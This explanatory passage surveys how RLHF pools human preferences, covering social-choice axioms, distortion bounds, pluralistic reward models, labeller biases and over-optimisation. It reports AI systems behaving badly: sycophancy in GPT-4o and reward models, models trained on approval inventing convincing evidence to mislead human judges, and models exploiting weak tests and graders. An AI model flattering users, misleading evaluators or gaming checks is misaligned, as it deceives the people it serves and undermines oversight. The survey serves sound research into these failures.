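$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$$

Here y′ is a randomly chosen opponent. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. The argument assumes that all responses are compared with the same mix of opponents and that each has its own freely adjustable score. The first assumption fails if Y is never compared with Z, which is why X can then come first.

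Because the mix of competing responses matters, adding ten paraphrases of Z to the sample would help Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, so that a group of paraphrases counts about as much as one response. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

Labellers can also exploit the Borda count. If the 55% who prefer X pretended to rank Z above Y, Y's average win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.45 and X would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

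Pooling labellers' preferences can still rank responses correctly by their average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, except for some unusual distributions. Mild differences in taste that affect all responses alike may come close to meeting this condition.

Fitting one score to all labellers' preferences fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and lose 0.1 each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 5 each. The average benefit of including the information is 0.92, but 80% of the labels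 favour leaving it out, so the response that includes it gets a fitted score 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't.

Each label records which response a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so more labels wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also caution that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

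### A range of scores for each response

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and gives the probability of a label as

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the prediction is 0.76. Raising A's standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 0.62. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores.

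The researchers tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They combined the halves without including which criterion applied to each pair. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. A cautious variant scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

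| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

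The two new models, which predict a distribution, did worse than the standard one until the researchers added caution. They did detect the mixture of labels, though. In the first version, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The hidden context here was a change of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect disagreement between people following the same instructions.

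### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, judges voting rules by basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every labeller prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
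- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the scores follow that ranking.

The X, Y, Z example violates the second axiom because the majority ranking is X, Y, Z, but the scores put Y first. The first axiom holds there, as it always does when every response has its own score and labellers compare all pairs equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

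A version of their construction shows how. Suppose two thirds of labellers value detail and accuracy equally, while one third want less detail and ignore accuracy. Three responses have these features:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

The majority of labellers rank the responses P, Q, R, and the minority rank them R, Q, P. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.47 and accuracy a weight of zero, because detail alone produces the spacing between the three scores that fits the labels.

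Adding a near-copy of each response turns every comparison between two originals into four nearly identical ones, which hardly changes the weights. Suppose R's copy has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more accuracy than R. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model gives it a lower score because it has less detail. Ordering these two responses correctly would reduce the loss so little that the comparisons on which the groups disagree determine the weights.

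Real reward models usually adjust their features during training, so the theorem doesn't describe them exactly. But in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width above one. They choose the responses to make a given class of model fail, so their proofs don't show how often this happens in practice.

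Large groups of labellers also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Without it, a response that is worse on every principle could get the higher score. For linear rewards, they restore Pareto optimality under idealised conditions in which the feature differences between compared responses are equal in size and spread evenly in all directions. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

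Another approach builds the axioms into the fitting. Ge and colleagues' alternative rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the response that wins the most majority contests, skipping any that would break unanimity or that no linear reward could place in that position. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise violations of the axioms. On a real dataset that records each annotator's labels, their linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

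### How much average benefit can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the policy that would give users the highest average utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best policy's average utility to the trained policy's. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

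They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and picks A over B with probability σ(b(u_A − u_B)), where b measures how reliably choices follow utilities. They consider one prompt at a time, unlimited data and a separate score for each response. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

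Suppose b is 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response. The other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other response. A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest when judged by the labels. But its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for every other response. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but the logistic function limits how much this can raise A's win rate.

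Nash learning, described earlier, achieves the best possible guarantee. Without a KL constraint, pooled Bradley–Terry scores have an upper bound equal to its square:

| b | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case for pooled scores lies somewhere between the two columns. For large b, it is at least about b, which is twice the best guarantee.

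When the policy must stay close to a reference model, the worst case for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with b. This worst case has no limit if the sampling method makes some pairs of responses much more common than independent draws would. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both settings.

The proof of the exponential result depends on most comparisons involving a response that the reference model almost never generates. The scores fit those comparisons well but get the order of the other two responses wrong, and the policy has to choose between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when the compared responses come from the reference model, as they often do. Their worst cases are therefore a reason for developers to compare responses the policy will generate, but they don't measure the harm in existing systems.

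### Every rule has a cost

One defence of pooling is that it does little damage when labellers disagree only mildly. The conditions under which pooling ranks responses correctly by average benefit support this, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it succeeds on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

A second reply is that fitting does respect the majority when only one person labels each pair, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes to Xiao and others. This is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is then just one person's choice.

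A more general defence of pooling is that no alternative satisfies every reasonable requirement. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to RLHF. By Arrow's theorem, if there are three or more options and people may rank them in any order, a rule that respects unanimity and ranks each pair using only people's preferences on that pair must give one person all the power. Sen's theorem shows that respecting unanimity can conflict with letting even two people decide matters personal to them. Some rules may still be better than others, but a critic of pooling has to show that the replacement has smaller drawbacks.

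### How much do people differ?

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned only the tastes of the people who trained them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from labellers in their training groups and 69.6% from labellers in held-out groups. The drop of 2.8 points suggests that most of what the models learned carried over to new labellers. But the figures date from 2022 and come from a small team working on the same project, so they are weak evidence about the public's preferences.

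Later datasets recruit more widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants, who came from 75 countries according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). It includes samples matched to the UK and US censuses and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants had no guidelines defining a good response, and some of their conversations were about values and controversial subjects, where disagreement is common. These choices make differences between people easier to see, so PRISM isn't a guide to how often labellers disagree about ordinary requests.

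Disagreement can also go unnoticed because labellers can't express a preference for something that none of the responses offers, as with the hedged egg answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that when candidates came from ordinary temperature sampling, every preference-learning method it tested failed to steer the model towards a given value. Deliberately sampling candidates that differed from one another produced a clear shift. The researchers then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, Italy, France, Brazil and India.

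*Hidden Consensus* cites work from 2026 in which both the labellers' demographics and how their disagreements were handled changed the trained model's behaviour.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

The simplest change is to keep every annotator's label, with an anonymous identifier. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean of several annotators' ratings, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update includes the individual annotations. This costs little if the developer already pays for several labels per pair, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Keeping individual labels doesn't resolve how to combine conflicting preferences, but the other alternatives generally need them.

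Suppose the larger group in the first example gets utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 from X, Y and Z, and the smaller group gets 0, 1 and 0.5. Different aims then lead to different policies:

| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X (majority) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Always Y (highest average) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| X 55% of the time, Y 45% (proportional) | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
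| X 29% of the time, Y 71% (best for worst-off group) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| X for the larger group, Y for the smaller (personalised) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

**Separate or mixture reward models** represent the groups without merging them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains an ensemble in which the share of reward models that prefer a response should match the share of people who do. In the example, a model with 55% weight that ranks X, Y, Z and a model with 45% weight that ranks Y, Z, X together reproduce all three shares exactly. Estimating those shares requires at least two labels on each pair, so the researchers had to discard every comparison with only one label when they applied the method to human data.

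Finding previously unidentified groups requires several labels from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing views, while two can reveal the mix of preferences under suitable conditions. Best-of-three choices can also be enough, and *MoPLEx*, described earlier, infers groups from full rankings.

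A mixture doesn't determine which policy to choose. The proportional option gives each group influence according to its size, but its average in the table is lower than that of always generating Y. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of rules designed for proportional influence and reports that they violate majority consistency except at one extreme setting.

**Protecting the worst-off group** means maximising the lowest of the groups' average rewards, which is the aim of a method called MaxMin-RLHF. In the table, this raises the larger group's average reward from 0.60 to 0.71 but lowers the overall average from 0.78 to 0.71. The developer needs a reward model for each group, with scores that can be compared between groups. Preference labels alone don't make the scores comparable, because they don't show whether a one-point gain matters as much to one group as to another.

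In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure each group against the best it could get from a single policy of its own, which avoids comparing scores between groups. Their algorithm learns a policy whose responses depend on which groups the user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. Each person supplies only one comparison, but the developer must define the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them during training and use. With enough data, every group gets the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population.

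Small groups need a lot of data because the error for a group depends on how many of its members supply labels. If a group makes up 5% of users, reaching the same precision for it as for the whole population takes about 20 times as many comparisons in total.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured the benefit on held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's own best policy would have given it 28% more utility. Knowing people's groups can therefore help, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than training a language model on open-ended prompts.

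**Personalisation** conditions the reward on the individual user. It needs a profile or a history of that person's choices, and it works only if these predict what the person will want next. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. The best frontier model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain, and larger models weren't reliably better. Models without the user's profile still did better than chance. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes this partly to overlap between personal and general preferences, so some of a "personalised" reward model's accuracy may come from predicting what most people like.

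## Is the preferred response the better one?

Even with a personalised reward model, each person's choices are the standard. But people sometimes choose the response that serves them worse, because it is easier to check, sounds more certain or repeats what they already believe. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 on people's choices between summaries.

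### Summaries that copied the source

Models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. A program that copied the source's first three sentences beat the trained models on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

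Accuracy explains part of this. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and a sentence lifted from the source usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

| Model | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
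| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on labels | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Accuracy therefore gave labellers a good reason to prefer the copied summaries to those of the other models. It explains less convincingly why human-written summaries lost so heavily. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick, and admit that they failed to catch this. The win rates couldn't reveal this habit because the same labelling firm supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

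### Length, formatting and agreement

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the preferred response in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected one. Positive sentiment and polite wording barely correlate with being preferred (0.017 and −0.007). Stronger biases may cancel out in these figures, since labellers may prefer a long answer when judging helpfulness and a short refusal when judging harmlessness.

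Length seems to matter more when members of the public vote. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses, consistently prefer longer and more complete answers. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. It reached second place, while the publicly released version later ranked far lower. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of formatting.

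People also favour responses that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models share this bias. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score. The model was instructed to write both kinds of response, so the percentage may be different for responses sampled without those instructions. Some of the reward models may also have scored the endorsing responses higher because they got the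 facts wrong, rather than because they learned from labellers to favour agreement.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

As shown earlier, more labels don't correct a bias that labellers share. To find out when such a bias reaches the reward model, Shapira and colleagues consider every pairing of a response that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. They average the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing response, weighting each response by how often the reference model generates it:

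$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}}\succ y_{\text{correct}})}{P(y_{\text{correct}}\succ y_{\text{agree}})}\right]$$

If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and labels are unlimited, agreeing responses get a higher average score exactly when B is positive. They can win most of the pairings and still score lower. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is especially clear. The log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60, so B, their weighted average, is −0.09, and the corrections get a slightly higher average score.

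Balancing the dataset doesn't remove the bias either. If half the users believe one side of a dispute and half believe the other, labellers who favour agreement teach the model to agree with both groups.

Training the policy can turn a mild bias into a strong one. Suppose responses that agree with the false belief win 60% of all pairings, so they score 0.41 higher, and the reference model gives such responses 20% of the time. The best policy agrees 27% of the time when β is 1 and 94% when β is 0.1. If the reference model agreed only once in a thousand responses, a β of 0.1 would raise that to about 5%.

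Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who shares the mistake will see agreement as correct. They didn't test this, but the arrangement is common when developers collect labels from users.

### Errors the labeller doesn't notice

A labeller who has to choose between two responses must mark one as preferred even when both are wrong. A labeller who knows the subject can at least see that both are wrong, but on harder questions the labeller may not notice an error.

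Suppose one response is right and the other is wrong but better argued. The labeller notices the error with probability q and then picks the right response. Otherwise, the labeller picks the better-argued response 80% of the time. Overall, the labeller picks the right response with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), which is above one half only if q is above 0.375. If q is 0.3, the labeller picks the right response 44% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the wrong one higher.

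In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to notice. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often each group approved wrong responses before and after reinforcement learning.

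| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely improved. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less, and people more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people overlook errors in assertive or long responses.

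These results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But until someone repeats the other experiments with the bugs fixed, the table is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and only its second row involves comparisons.

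*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with satisfaction ratings. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can also mispredict what labellers would prefer. Early in training, the responses it scores highly are mostly better ones, so training on the scores improves the policy. As training continues, the policy produces more responses that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls, a problem called over-optimisation.

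Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people because, as Lambert explains, asking people throughout training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

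They described the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. The first sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and the second sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, picking the best of n responses gives:

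| d | KL divergence | Approximate n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With larger reward models, the peak came later and the decline was gentler. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but used about ten times as much divergence, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so these curves leave out labeller bias. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would avoid this kind of decline but would still reward whatever biases people share.

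Later work found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too. Combining several reward models helps, but Oprea and Bâra note in their literature review that it doesn't remove every weakness a policy can exploit.

Shapira and colleagues show that stronger optimization can reverse the direction of a change. Suppose corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 1% score 3. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 17% of the time at β = 1 but 52% at β = 0.5, because stronger optimization gives more weight to the few very high scores. A short or cautious training run can therefore make a reward model look safer than it is.

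### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one likely cause of a model's sycophancy. These clicks aren't comparisons, so the case isn't direct evidence that training on comparisons makes a model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the clicks and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The post doesn't describe the labels behind that primary signal.

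However, comparisons may have failed as a safeguard. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the overall results looked good. Such trials measure clicks, usage and choices between responses shown side by side. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests.

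OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning favours whichever reward is easiest to increase. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed one signal at a time, so it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can subtract a length penalty from each response's score. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench added length corrections after models began scoring unrealistically well, including one with 7 billion parameters that appeared to beat GPT-4. The size of the penalty is hard to set because some responses are longer for good reasons.

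Oprea and Bâra's "bias-aware" reward model receives the text along with each response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it refuses the request. Adding these measurements raised the accuracy of the best of ten models from 72% to 83% on Anthropic's data. When the researchers added the measurements one at a time, toxicity helped most.

But the accuracy figure only measures how well the model predicts people's choices. If labellers favour long responses, a model that is given the length can reproduce that bias more closely. Reducing the bias would require removing the effect of length from the final score, and Oprea and Bâra did not test this or a policy trained on their scores. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that refusal rates and similarity to the prompt were almost identical for preferred and dispreferred responses. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain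 to interactions between the measurements.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the earlier example with a 60% preference for agreement, λ is 0.41, which brings agreement back to the reference model's 20% but no lower. They didn't train a policy this way, but cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when picking the best of several samples. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, because the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

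### Helping the labeller

Written criteria can stop labellers from favouring responses with a known flaw. If Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise copying, copied summaries would probably have won less often. Criteria can't help with a flaw that nobody anticipated or that labellers can't see.

For errors labellers can't see, tools and time probably matter more. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments described earlier, labels improved the reward model far more when labellers had search engines and other tools. The disputed experiments on reading and programming suggest that even experienced people may struggle under time pressure. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on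 their own RLHF model.

An "all bad" option lets labellers avoid naming a winner when every response is wrong. NVIDIA's labellers had a similar option in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Dropping these pairs from the training data keeps the model from learning to favour the less bad response. Treating the label as a low rating for every response would preserve more information. Neither approach helps if the labeller doesn't realise that the responses are wrong.

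Checking responses against known answers doesn't require human judgment. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often than those trained on the flawed rewards. An incomplete check has its own problems. In their programming experiment, the reward required a program to pass only two simple tests, and in one example the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. Lambert notes that models trained on checkable tasks now also exploit graders and testing software.

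### When there is no answer to check

No program can verify whether a condolence letter has the right tone. When people ask for writing like this, their preferences are a large part of what makes one response better than another, and training on an automatic score instead can work less well. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on human choices of positive, happy text and another on the scores of a classifier built from product reviews. Labellers preferred the first model's text 77% of the time.

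Better presentation can also be a real improvement. Lambert compared Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after DPO and found that the versions trained with DPO kept the same facts but put definitions first and added headings and lists. DPO also improved Tülu 3's mathematics, coding and instruction-following, although a language model produced most of the preference labels.

These gains aren't guaranteed. Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that DPO had improved results in human evaluations but lowered benchmark scores. Olmo 3's developers released a version that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that scored highest on chat benchmarks.
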